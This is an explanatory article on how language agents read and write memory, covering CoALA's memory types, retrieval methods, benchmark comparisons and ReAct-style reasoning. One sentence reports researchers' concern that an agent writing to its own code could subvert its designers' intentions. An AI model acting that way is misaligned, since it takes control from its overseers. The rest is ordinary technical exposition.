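# Retrieval, Reasoning and Learning in Language Agents: How Memory Is Read and Written During a Task

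## What are a language agent's internal actions, and what does each one read and write?

A language agent is a computer program that uses a language model, a system trained to continue text, to work towards a goal over many steps. At each step, the program gives the model a description of the situation, the model outputs text that names an action, and the program carries out that action and includes the result in the next description. Coding assistants that edit files and run tests work this way. Engineers call the program around the model the harness.

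Many actions in this loop change the outside world, such as sending an email or moving a robot arm. Others, which researchers call internal actions, change only the information the agent has to work with. The usual names for these are retrieval (looking something up in the agent's notes), reasoning (working through a problem in writing) and learning (saving a lesson for later).

Agents need internal actions because a language model keeps nothing between calls. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* likewise has developers send the full conversation history with every request by default. A chat looks continuous only because the harness puts the whole earlier exchange in front of each new message. Both companies can now store the history on their own servers so that developers don't have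 to resend it, but the earlier text still counts as input. OpenAI bills for all of it again on each call, and Anthropic's version, still in beta, expires five minutes after the last request.

So the harness has to store whatever should last and put it back into the input when the model needs it. But each model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words) for a single request, and the model's own output and reasoning count towards it. An agent that works for weeks will produce far more text than fits, so at every step something has to choose which past text to include.

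### The four memories

Most researchers describe these stores using terms from *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (CoALA; Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023). In CoALA, working memory is whatever the agent has available for the current decision, such as the latest observation, the current goal and anything it has just looked up or worked out. For each model call, the harness builds the input from part of working memory, then parses the reply back into working memory, for example as an action name and its arguments. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, March 2026), a survey, defines working memory more narrowly, as whatever fits in the current context window. The two definitions differ only in edge cases, such as a variable that the harness holds but leaves out of the prompt, which is part of working memory under CoALA's definition but not under Du's.

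Long-term memory sits outside the current context, where later steps or later sessions can read it. Sumers and colleagues divide it by content:

- Episodic memory holds records of what happened, like a log of tool calls or a past conversation.
- Semantic memory holds facts and general lessons. Du gives the example of a user who corrects a date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February. The corrections are episodic records, and the conclusion that this user wants the day before the month is a semantic one.
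- Procedural memory holds know-how. Sumers and colleagues put two quite different things here: the agent's own code, and the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. (How far an agent can question its weights as it would a set of notes is a separate problem.)

An agent can start out with no episodes and no facts. Somebody has to supply the procedural part, though, since without it nothing runs.

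These distinctions are older than language models. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, traces them back to the psychologist Endel Tulving, who separated episodic from semantic memory in 1972. It then follows them through the AI program Soar, which had a separate store for each, to CoALA.

### What each action reads and writes

Sumers and colleagues define each internal action by the memory it reads and the memory it writes. Retrieval reads long-term memory and writes to working memory, as when an agent searches its old conversations or loads a program it saved last month. Reasoning both reads and writes working memory. The model uses what is there to produce a summary, a plan or a diagnosis, which the harness keeps for the next call. This output is lost when the task ends unless another action saves it.

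Learning writes to long-term memory. In most machine-learning papers, learning means changing a model's weights. Here it also includes adding a line to a log, saving a one-sentence lesson or writing a new function into the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues point out that saving text is cheaper and quicker than updating weights. They worry about writing to procedural memory, because a bad write there can introduce bugs or let the agent subvert what its designers intended.

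External actions, called grounding, interact with the outside world and write the result to working memory as text. The outside world can be a physical place, a digital system such as a website, or people and other agents in conversation.

Not every agent has all three internal actions. SayCan, a Google system from 2022 that directs a robot in a kitchen, has none by this account. It scores a fixed list of 551 robot skills and runs the highest-scoring one. ReAct, from the same year, reasons in text before each external action but has no long-term memory to retrieve from or write to. Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves working programs as skills, has all three.

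Designers can also use the classification to specify which memories an agent may read and which it may write. Sumers and colleagues sketch a shopping assistant for a shop's website. It can read each customer's past purchases and conversations from episodic memory and write new ones there. It has read-only access to the catalogue (semantic memory) and its own code (procedural memory), because it should not edit either.

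### How the agent chooses: the decision cycle

In CoALA, the agent chooses its next action through a repeating decision cycle with a planning stage and an execution stage. During planning, it proposes one or more candidate actions and evaluates them if there are several. It then selects one, or rejects them all and proposes again. During execution, it carries out the selected action and takes in any observation, and then the cycle repeats.

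Internal actions occur at different points in the cycle. During planning, the agent retrieves and reasons as often as it needs to in order to choose either an external action or a learning action. In theory, the agent therefore decides to save a lesson just as it decides to press a button, but in practice many harnesses save at fixed moments.

Real agents often skip parts of this sequence. ReAct generates a single action after its reasoning, without comparing alternatives. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method for puzzles and writing tasks, goes through the whole sequence. It proposes several partial solutions, has the model rate them, and backtracks when one looks bad. Sumers and colleagues thought most agents of 2023 were closer to ReAct.

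The cycle comes from older AI research on production systems, which are collections of rules called productions, each with a condition and an action. The logician Emil Post used such rules in 1943 to study what formal systems can derive. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later used them to model human problem solving. A toy example in their 1972 book is a thermostat rule: if the temperature is above 72 degrees and the furnace is on, turn the furnace off. With thousands of rules, several will match at once, so the system needs a procedure for choosing among them.

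Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, uses rules to choose and carry out its actions, which it calls operators. Some rules propose operators, others rank them, Soar selects one, and further rules apply it. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) lists the ways this can fail: no rule proposes an operator, nothing in memory helps Soar choose between several operators, or Soar doesn't know how to apply the one it selected. Each failure is called an impasse, and Soar opens a smaller problem to resolve it. A process called chunking then turns any resolution Soar finds into a new rule, so the same impasse need not happen again.

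Sumers and colleagues argue that a language model can replace the rules in systems like Soar. A rule rewrites one string into another. A model also takes a string and extends it, but it assigns probabilities to many possible continuations and samples one. This removes the main burden of the older systems, which needed people to write the rules by hand and only worked in domains they could describe in formal logic. The drawback is that people can no longer read the rules.

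Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared ten older architectures with forty-two recent systems. They found modern versions of individual pieces of Soar, such as diagnosing a failure, branching off to fix it, and changing later behaviour as a result. They found no system that links a classified impasse to a protected sub-problem and then compiles the solution into a rule with the right conditions attached. The classifications are provisional and were made by one person, so the exact verdicts could change.

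### The loop as two formulas

Du compresses the whole loop into two lines:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\; \mathcal{R}(M_t, x_t),\; g_t\big)$$

$$M_{t+1} = \mathcal{U}(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

The subscript $t$ counts steps. In the top line, $x_t$ is the input at that step, which may be a user's message, a sensor reading or the output of a tool. $M_t$ is the agent's memory at that step, and the read operation $\mathcal{R}$ takes the memory and the input and returns the part of the memory that seems relevant. The agent's current goals are $g_t$. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model with a prompt, turns all this into an action, $a_t$. The model's parameters are $\theta$.

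In the last line, the write operation $\mathcal{U}$ produces the next memory, $M_{t+1}$, from the old memory, the input, the action, the feedback from the environment ($o_t$) and any signal of success or failure ($r_t$), such as a test result or a score.

$\mathcal{R}$ corresponds to retrieval and $\mathcal{U}$ to learning. Reasoning happens inside $\pi_\theta$ and has no symbol of its own, so the formulas don't show how an agent arrived at its plan.

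Besides adding entries, Du writes, $\mathcal{U}$ in a well-designed system summarises, removes duplicates, ranks entries by priority, settles contradictions and sometimes deletes. This work matters because the agent can't fully see the world and uses $M_t$ as a substitute. Ideally, $M_t$ would keep everything from the past that bears on the next choice and drop the rest. No agent achieves this, partly because it can't know in advance which details will matter. The agent's actions also determine what goes into memory, and memory shapes later actions, so a bad entry can do damage long after the step that created it.

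### Boiling water with a broken stove

*CLIN* (Majumder, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of these actions. Its agent, also called CLIN, runs in ScienceWorld, a text-only simulation of a house, its grounds and a few workshops, with tasks from elementary science. The agent had practised boiling in one version of the house with a working stove and in another with a broken stove and a lighter. From these attempts it wrote the general lesson that a substance can be heated by using a heat source, such as a stove or a lighter, on its container. In a new house with a broken stove, it soon earned points by using a lighter.

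Suppose an agent with that lesson in its notes has to boil water in a kitchen it has never seen. Its working memory holds the task and a description of the room, which includes a metal pot of water, a stove and a lighter. It proposes turning on the stove. No other candidate looks better, so the harness sends the command, and the simulator returns a message that the stove is broken. That message goes into working memory, ending the first cycle.

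In the second cycle, the agent searches its long-term memory, using the task and the failure as a cue, and copies the lesson about heat sources into the model's context, alongside the failure. The model drops the stove from the plan and proposes either looking for an oven in another room or using the lighter. It chooses the lighter because it is within reach. The harness sends the command, and the water boils.

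In the third cycle, the agent learns by saving a record of the attempt and a note that the stove in this kitchen is broken and the lighter works.

| Step | Action | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the stove | External | Working memory (the chosen command) | The kitchen; the failure report goes into working memory |
| Recalls the lesson about heat sources | Retrieval | Semantic memory, with a cue from working memory | Working memory |
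| Revises the plan | Reasoning | Working memory | Working memory |
| Heats the pot with the lighter | External | Working memory (the chosen command) | The kitchen; the result goes into working memory |
| Saves the attempt and the note | Learning | Working memory | Episodic and semantic memory |

CLIN is a bit more rigid than this. It reads its memory before setting each new goal, whether or not something has gone wrong, and writes to it only once per attempt, at the end. It writes a new list of short lessons and no log of events.

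The run above is also a good case. Across its boiling tasks CLIN averaged only 16.3 points out of 100, even with lessons from other houses and repeated tries. Majumder and colleagues put this down to a step the agent never mastered, which was measuring the temperature of the substance as it heated. An agent can't write a useful lesson about something it has never managed to do. (They used GPT-4, which is far behind current models.)

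Another of their failures shows why it helps to distinguish the actions. To boil gallium, a metal, CLIN needed an oven or a blast furnace. Its memory held one lesson that boiling requires the stove, and another that a different heat source, such as an oven, may be necessary if the first is too weak. CLIN kept retrieving the stove lesson and kept failing. The right advice was in memory, so the error was in retrieval. When an agent gives a wrong answer, Du recommends asking whether the information was never saved, a summary lost it, the search returned the wrong record, or the model reasoned badly about the right one, since each problem needs a different fix.

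### Why the labels can be disputed

The table lists the heat-source lesson under semantic memory, though not everyone would classify it that way. Nguyen and Shareghi (2024), who built an agent directly on CLIN's design in *One STEP at a time*, describe CLIN's store of lessons as episodic. They also describe Voyager's skill store as episodic, whereas Sumers and colleagues call it procedural. Reflexion is an agent that writes itself a note after a failed attempt. Sumers and colleagues call these notes semantic, Nguyen and Shareghi call them episodic, and Du lists them as "reflective episodic".

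A lesson from a failed attempt is hard to classify because it is a general statement that comes out of a particular event and may only make sense in light of it. *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) makes the related point that a single episode can yield both a fact and a guideline for how to act. For example, an agent could learn from one episode that "The stove in this kitchen is broken," which is a fact, and "Check for a lighter before giving up on the stove," which is closer to a procedure.

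One response is to treat the types as loose vocabulary, as Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning to Remember*. They warn against reading too much into the comparison with human memory, and sort systems by where the information is physically stored and what happens to it over its life. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) calls CoALA's split a default reference taxonomy but also sorts memory by operation (forming, managing and retrieving it).

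The memory types are still worth distinguishing because they need different upkeep. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) criticises CoALA for naming semantic and episodic memory without giving them different rules for updating or fading. A factual claim should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory that a user corrected the agent yesterday can fade unless it turns out to be part of a pattern. According to *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, mixing the types in one search index also lets a large volume of event records crowd out the much smaller number of facts.

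But the direction of reading and writing is a more reliable way to tell actions apart. Voyager's agent writes to its skill library after a success and copies from it before a later task, so it is learning and then retrieving, whatever the library is called. Fan and Lan extend this idea. They point out that "memory" as a feature label can mean a saved checkpoint, an event log, a searchable store, the active context or a library of runnable skills. For each, they would ask what information it uses, what triggers it, what persists afterwards, and whether the result changes what the agent does later.

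This test depends on where we draw the boundary between the agent and the world. If the weights count as long-term memory, every reasoning step also reads long-term memory, which makes reasoning harder to distinguish from retrieval. Searching Wikipedia raises a similar problem, and Sumers and colleagues classify the search by who controls the source. The live site is part of the outside world because other people can edit it at any time, so searching it is an external action. An offline copy that only the agent can write to is part of its memory, so searching it is retrieval, even if the query and the result are the same.

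## How does an agent find what it needs in long-term memory?

Retrieval copies records from long-term memory into working memory, so an agent needs a way to choose which records to copy. An agent with few notes could avoid the choice by reading all of them every time, since some context windows now hold a million tokens or more. But this takes more compute as the notes accumulate and, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, models tend to overlook information in the middle of a long input.

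*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town where a language model controls 25 characters. A user asked one of them, Isabella, who works in the town's café, what she was passionate about these days. When the model was given a summary of all her memories, it answered vaguely about organisation and cleanliness. It gave a more specific answer from a handful of relevant memories, saying that she loved making people feel welcome and planning events like her Valentine's Day party.

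An agent can find what it needs by having the language model read the notes and choose from them, by looking up the current situation in a table, by ranking records with a formula, or by searching files the way a programmer searches code.

### Letting the model pick from a list

The simplest method is to put every note in the prompt and ask the model which ones apply. CLIN, the ScienceWorld agent from the boiling example, works this way. Its memory is a numbered list of short lessons, such as "Moving to the greenhouse SHOULD BE NECESSARY to find the pea seeds". Before each action, CLIN prompts the model to scan the list, decide whether any lesson applies given the latest observation, and write down the numbers of any it used. The model gives a reason and the next action in the same reply, so retrieval needs no separate model call. The numbers also let a person see which lessons the model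 reported using.

This takes few tokens while the list is short. The lists that Majumder and colleagues print have 12 to 15 lessons, and the model reads every lesson at each step. A list of several thousand lessons would leave little room for anything else in the context window.

The model typically fails by picking a lesson that sounds right but isn't. CLIN kept choosing the stove to heat gallium even though its list of lessons also included the advice it needed. Majumder and colleagues say the problem is worst on the first attempts in a new house, because different lessons apply under different starting conditions.

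Nguyen and Shareghi suspected that the long list was part of the problem. Their agent, STEP, divides CLIN's work among several prompts. A Planner reads the whole list, the task, the actions and results so far, and a short strategy saved from the last attempt. It returns a subtask, such as finding the thermometer, along with the relevant lessons. An Executor then chooses actions, and it receives only the lessons the Planner passed on. An Evaluator checks each proposed action against the rules in the full list (for example, that a certain action does not contribute to the goal) and sends the action back if it breaks one.

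Nguyen and Shareghi tested STEP on 18 ScienceWorld tasks, nine short and nine long. ScienceWorld is large for a text game, with about 200,000 possible combinations of actions and objects at each step. The agent had five attempts at each task, with up to 37 steps for a short task and 70 for a long one, and its best attempt counted. STEP averaged 67.4 points out of 100, against 57.2 for CLIN on the same model, gpt-4o-mini. Nguyen and Shareghi count 12 of the 18 tasks as completed, but the average score reached 100 on only five, so the count presumably includes tasks the agent finished in only some runs. These scores come from a small 2024 model and are mainly of historical interest.

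When Nguyen and Shareghi removed the Planner, the average fell by 10.9 points, back to about CLIN's level. But the Planner both chooses lessons and breaks the task into subtasks, so we can't tell from this ablation (a test that removes one part of a system) how much of the gain came from choosing lessons well.

One of their cases does suggest that irrelevant lessons can hurt. The agent had to measure the temperature of a substance in the living room, but first it had to find a thermometer, which was in the kitchen. Without a Planner, the agent went straight to the substance and lost 100 points for skipping a step, even when its memory correctly gave the thermometer's location. Lessons about the substance, such as that the agent had to go to the living room to find it, made things worse. With the Planner, the Executor's only subtask was to find the thermometer, so it went to look for one.

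A bad subtask will also produce a bad selection of lessons. In another task, the agent had to find a wolf and identify its stages of life. The Planner was in the art studio and decided that a painting of a wolf would do. The Executor saw only the painting subtask, so it mixed colours and never went outside, where it might have found a real wolf.

### Asking the model what it already knows

An agent that needs to boil gallium could ask a model "Which of these notes bears on boiling gallium?" or "What could boil gallium?" The first question draws on a store of records, while the second draws on the model's weights. The two can look alike because in both cases the harness sends text to the model and gets text back.

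In CoALA, Sumers and colleagues have the agent access its weights through reasoning actions, so by their definition answering the second question is reasoning. The distinction matters in practice because people can read, correct or delete a note in a file, whereas changing a fact in the weights can mean editing or retraining the model. Han and colleagues rate weights and other storage inside the model as the weakest of the types they compare for auditing and deletion. A file search returns nothing when it finds no match, but a model can give a confident answer about something it never learned.

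It can be hard to tell which memory an agent used. Nguyen and Shareghi show one STEP run in which the agent had to measure the melting point of lead, then choose a red box if it was above 50 degrees Celsius and a green box if it was below. The agent found a thermometer that read 10 degrees. It chose the red box without ever heating the lead, and the simulator marked the task as completed. Lead melts at about 327 degrees, which a language model will have seen many times in training, so the answer probably came from the model's weights. It could also have been a lesson from an earlier attempt or a lucky guess.

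### Looking up the situation

CLIN's stove lesson caused trouble because it didn't specify when it applied. Key-value retrieval makes the condition explicit. Each record has a key, which describes a kind of situation, and a value, which gives advice for it. The agent works out what situation it is in and reads only the advice stored under the matching key.

In *AutoGuide*, Fu, Kim and colleagues (2024) built an agent that writes its own keys. It starts from two attempts at the same training task, one with a higher score, and finds the step where they first diverge. A language model writes the key, which is a description of the situation at that step. The model then compares the two attempts and writes the value, which is a guideline based on what the better attempt did. In one pair, the attempts diverged on the front page of a copy of Reddit. The key was "On the Reddit main page", and the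 value was a guideline on which link to click to reach a particular forum.

The model sometimes described the same situation in slightly different words, which would have scattered related advice across several keys. So before AutoGuide saves a new key, it prompts a model to check whether an existing key already covers the situation. If one does, AutoGuide saves the guideline under that key.

At every step of a task, the agent describes its current situation. If the description matches a stored key, the harness fetches the guidelines under that key. If the key has more than a set number $k$ of guidelines, another model call picks the best $k$. If no key matches, the agent continues without guidance. Each step therefore requires at least one extra model call, but the agent never has to read the whole store.

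Fu and colleagues compared AutoGuide with ExpeL, an agent that puts all its guidelines in every prompt. On the Reddit copy, with GPT-4-turbo, AutoGuide completed 47.1% of tasks, ExpeL 21.8%, and ReAct, which had no guidelines, 8.0%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, they scored 46%, 35% and 30% with the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. ExpeL and AutoGuide also wrote their guidelines differently, so the gaps between them don't separate the effect of retrieval from the effect of guideline quality.

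The ablations on WebShop come closer to testing the keys themselves:

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No guidelines or descriptions (ReAct) | 30% |
| Descriptions of the situation, no guidelines | 36% |
| Guidelines chosen from the raw history, no descriptions | 37% |
| Guidelines chosen through the descriptions (AutoGuide) | 46% |

A description of the situation helped a little even without advice, perhaps because it made the agent check where it was before acting. The description also made the right advice easier to choose, since the same kind of guidelines did much better with descriptions as keys than without them.

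The success rate rose from 42% with one retrieved guideline per step to 46% with two and 47% with three, then fell to 43% with five. Irrelevant advice can be worse than no advice. When Fu and colleagues let the agents retry failed tasks with a note on what went wrong, plain ReAct completed 51% of WebShop tasks, while the version with ExpeL's full list completed only 42%.

This method fails when the agent misdescribes its situation or meets one that no key covers. Keys can also be too narrow to match any later situation, or so broad that each one holds advice for several cases.

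An agent can match keys by comparing embeddings, without calling a language model. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how close two embeddings are by the angle between them, and it is higher when the angle is smaller.

*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) compared the two ways of matching on 148 questions. Each method had only a list of attribute names and some record counts from which to judge whether the store held a record the agent should still use. On short lists, averaging 2.6 names, none of five language models reliably beat a cosine lookup, so a model call may bring no benefit when the table of keys is small. On lists padded to 60 names, the lookup's score fell by 0.18, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, the two best models on these lists, lost only 0.06 to 0.07. The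 other three models' scores fell along with the lookup's.

### Ranking memories with a formula

Keys suit situations that recur. The characters in *Generative Agents* needed something looser, because they record whatever they see and could need any of it later. Each character has one long list of observations in plain language, with the time it made each one and the time it last read it. To choose among them, the harness gives every memory a score:

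$$\text{score} = \alpha_{\text{rec}} \cdot \text{recency} + \alpha_{\text{imp}} \cdot \text{importance} + \alpha_{\text{rel}} \cdot \text{relevance}$$

- Recency is $0.995^{h}$, where $h$ is the number of hours in the game since the character last read the memory. It halves roughly every six days.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10. The harness asks the language model for it once, when the character first stores the memory. In the prompt, brushing teeth is an example of a 1 and a break-up is an example of a 10.
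- Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's embedding and the embedding of a query, such as a description of what the character is doing now.

These three numbers have different ranges, so the harness rescales each one, setting the lowest value among the memories to 0 and the highest to 1. The weights $\alpha$ are all 1. The highest-scoring memories that fit in the context window go into the prompt.

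Here is an invented example. A household agent wants to boil water and has three memories. The query is "boil water in the kitchen".

| Memory | Hours since last read | Importance | Cosine similarity | Rescaled recency | Rescaled importance | Rescaled relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stove in this kitchen is broken | 200 | 7 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Wiped the stove after lunch | 2 | 2 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 |
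| The smoke alarm went off and everyone left the house | 100 | 9 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.38 |

The raw recency values are $0.995^{200} \approx 0.367$ for the broken stove, $0.995^{2} \approx 0.990$ for the wiped stove and $0.995^{100} \approx 0.606$ for the smoke alarm. Rescaling gives the smoke alarm a recency of $(0.606 - 0.367)/(0.990 - 0.367) \approx 0.38$.

With all three terms, the broken stove ranks first, as it should. Without importance, the wiped stove ranks first with 1.60, because that memory is recent and mentions a stove, and the broken stove drops to 1.00. Without relevance, the smoke alarm ranks first with 1.38 and the broken stove ranks last. Without recency, the broken stove stays first, but the smoke alarm ranks above the wiped stove, with 1.00 to 0.60.

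Because of the rescaling, adding an irrelevant memory can change the order of the others. For example, a fourth memory, about changing a light bulb, might have been last read 1,000 hours ago, with an importance of 2 and a similarity of 0.30. It scores 0, but it stretches the recency scale, which raises the smoke alarm's recency from 0.38 to 0.61. The smoke alarm's total is now 1.61, just above the wiped stove's 1.60.

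Computing the score at reading time takes only one new embedding and some arithmetic. Most of the computation happens at writing time, when the harness makes one model call and one embedding per memory. Rating importance this early is a weakness, because the agent doesn't yet know what the memory will be useful for. Buying a lighter probably rates a 2, and the rating stays a 2 even if the stove later breaks and the agent needs the lighter. Reading a memory also resets its recency, so a memory that ranks well once is more likely to rank well again.

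Most retrieval-based memories still use this score, according to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*. Later versions tend to change one part of it. *GATSim* (2025), a simulation of how people travel around a city, keeps recency and importance but replaces the single relevance term with matching by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time.

### Searching files by keyword or through an index

Many current agents keep their memory in ordinary files. *IFCMemoryBench* (2026) gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which reads notes from a plain text file and edits the file to add, change or delete them. Once such files outgrow the context window, the agent has to search them.

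Keyword search matches the words themselves. The simplest tool is grep, a command that returns every line containing a given string or pattern. It needs no preparation and always searches the current files. BM25, a standard ranking formula, orders documents by how often the query's words appear in them and gives rare words more weight.

Embedding search finds text by meaning. The harness first cuts the files into chunks and stores an embedding of each one in an index. At search time it embeds the query and returns the chunks whose embeddings are closest. The embedding pipeline in *Keyword search is all you need* (2026), for instance, uses 300-token chunks that overlap by 20%, so that a sentence on a boundary still appears whole in one of them. Someone has to run and pay for the embedding model, and the index goes stale if a file changes and the harness doesn't embed it again.

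Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Grep All You Need?* that grep returns nothing if the agent never guesses a word in the record. Embedding search can find a paraphrase, but it also returns passages on the same topic that don't answer the question.

Some systems also index the links between records. HippoRAG, which *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* describes, uses a model to extract people, places and other entities from the text and joins them into a graph. It starts from the entities named in a question and spreads a score outward along the links, so it can reach a record that shares no words with the question. This search depends on the extraction step, which now causes many of the system's errors.

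### How the search methods compare

Sen and colleagues tested grep against embedding search on 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about long conversations spread over many sessions. They used their own harness, Chronos, and three commercial ones: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. They also varied how the results reached the model. Either the harness put them straight into the context, or it wrote them to a file that the model then had to open. Across ten pairings of model and harness, these are five of the results, as the percentage of questions answered correctly:

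| Model and harness | Grep, in context | Grep, in a file | Embeddings, in context | Embeddings, in a file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Chronos | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.4, Codex | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Chronos | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |

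Grep beat embedding search in all ten pairings when the results went straight into the context, but embedding search won in five when they went into a file. Changing the harness mattered about as much as changing the search method. With Claude Opus 4.6, grep scored 93.1% in Chronos and 76.7% in Claude Code. Codex scored nearly 38 points lower when it had to open a file to read grep's results, although the search was the same.

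The exact gaps should be read with caution, because with 116 questions, chance alone can move a score by about six points either way. Sen and colleagues also ran a second experiment that added irrelevant sessions step by step. Its last step should match the first experiment, since both include all sessions and put results in the context. Yet grep with Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 76.7% in the first experiment and 94.0% in this last step. In Chronos with the same model, embedding search beat grep by 92.2% to 89.7%. Chronos also starts by giving the agent 15 results from an embedding search, which may have affected its grep scores.

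The benchmark probably also favours grep, because its answers are often exact dates, counts or preferences that appear word for word in the conversation. Sen and colleagues say that scientific texts, where authors paraphrase each other, could give a different result.

*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions over a fixed collection of documents. An agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69.0% of the questions correctly with an embedding search tool, and 80.0% with grep, file reading and other command-line tools instead. The cost of the whole test fell from $1,440 to $1,016. The agent was not searching its own notes, but the search problem is much the same.

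Li and colleagues' explanation is that the command-line agent made better use of what it found. The embedding agent had often found some or all of the right documents, but its tool returned only short snippets. The command-line agent could search inside a document for a name, read the lines around it and check a detail. This extra searching fills up the context window, so they cut each result to a maximum length and cleared old ones. They accept that conventional indexes still work well for large collections that don't change.

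Combining keyword and embedding search often works better than either alone. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* tested eight memory systems on questions about full scientific papers. On a collection of 252 papers about language models, adding BM25 keyword search to embedding search improved results more than any other single change. The papers were full of distinctive names for models and settings, which keyword search handles well. With BM25 added, three quite different systems, including one that just returned the closest chunks, scored within 0.03 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

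The amount of retrieved text can matter more than the method. On the other collection, of 81 papers, a graph-based system called Graphiti came first by a wide margin, but it returned up to 2.6 million characters per question. When every system was limited to about 30,000 characters, Graphiti scored 5.27, near the bottom, and the plain system scored 7.25.

To combine a keyword search and an embedding search, the harness has to merge two ranked lists whose scores aren't comparable. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) uses reciprocal rank fusion, a common method that uses only the ranks. A record gets $1/(60 + r)$ from each list, where $r$ is its rank there, and the harness adds these up. A record that comes third in both lists gets $2/63 \approx 0.0317$. One that comes first in the keyword list and tenth in the embedding list gets $1/61 + 1/70 \approx 0.0307$. So a record that ranks high in both lists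 can score slightly above one that ranks first in one list and lower in the other.

How much of this a new agent needs depends partly on upkeep. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an architecture review where the design included an embedding database and a knowledge graph before anyone had asked the system a question. It recommends starting with full-text search, because a person can see why it returned a result, and adding embeddings only after searches keep failing because the query and the stored text use different words.

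### Writing a better query

All of these methods depend on what the agent searches for. The agent's current input often makes a poor query. After a few steps, most of that input may be tool output and instructions, and a single embedding has to represent all of it. The input may also use different words from the stored note. If a user complains that the hob is dead and the note reads "stove broken, lighter works", a keyword search for "hob" won't find it. Even a search with the right words may miss a record that matters for a less obvious reason.

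*Generative Agents* writes new queries to find relevant memories that the current observation doesn't mention. When one character notices another, the harness fills in the template "What is [observer]'s relationship with the [observed entity]?" For example, when John sees his son Eddy out for a short walk, the search returns memories that Eddy is composing music for a class and likes to walk while he thinks about music. The observation didn't mention music, but the model can now suggest that John ask how the piece is going. When a character looks back over its recent life, the harness shows the model the 100 latest records, asks for three questions that those records could answer, and uses the questions as queries.

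AutoGuide's description of the situation and STEP's subtask each replace a long history with one line that is easier to match.

Different tools also need different queries. *A-RAG* (2026) gives its agent an embedding search, which takes the user's question, and a keyword search, whose instructions call for one to three words at a time, such as a name or a technical term. The instructions list "the person who invented the telephone" as a bad query, since a passage about Alexander Graham Bell might not contain that phrase.

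An agent that searches in a loop can also improve its query as it goes. Li and colleagues show an agent searching an offline copy of Wikipedia. It first searches for "Spider-Man" and keeps only lines that contain the word "title". This turns up an article called "Spider-Man in film". It then searches for that exact name and finds a passage that names other writers on a screenplay linked to James Cameron. The agent couldn't have started with the second query because it learned the article's name from the first search.

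When a search finds nothing, the agent can't easily tell whether the note doesn't exist or it used the wrong word for it. It can try synonyms ("hob", "stove", "cooker") before giving up, though each attempt takes another step. An outline of what the store covers, such as the attribute names that Mullick and Tüzün gave their models, would also help the agent know whether there is anything to look for.

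## How does an agent reason in working memory and revise an answer until it meets the constraints?

Once an agent has retrieved the relevant notes, it reasons about them by writing text that later model calls can read. If an agent planning a trip writes that the flights and hotel leave $420 for everything else, it can read that figure ten steps later without adding up the prices again. Mistakes persist in the same way, so if the correct figure was $240, every later step that uses the note starts from the wrong amount.

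### Thinking between actions

Before 2022, researchers mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. Some used chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning steps before answering a question. Others prompted models to output actions directly. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had one model alternate between reasoning and acting.

Suppose $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions the environment accepts, such as "go to cabinet 1", and $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all possible texts. A ReAct agent chooses its next action $\hat{a}_t$ from $\mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$. A choice from $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation. Its only effect is on the context $c_t$, which is everything the model can see:

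$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

In ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the agent might have to put a spray bottle on the toilet. It first writes that it needs to find one and lists likely places, such as the cabinets and the countertop. Then it checks them one at a time. When it finds the bottle, it writes that the next step is to take it. Yao and colleagues saw agents without such notes lose track of what they had already done.

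They tested the method with PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, and removed either the thoughts or the actions to see what each contributed. The scores are percentages of tasks or questions:

| Test | Acting only | Reasoning only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (best of six prompts) | 45 | not tested | 71 |
| WebShop | 30.1 | not tested | 40.0 |
| FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia) | 58.9 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
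| HotpotQA (questions that need several facts) | 25.7 | 29.4 | 27.4 |

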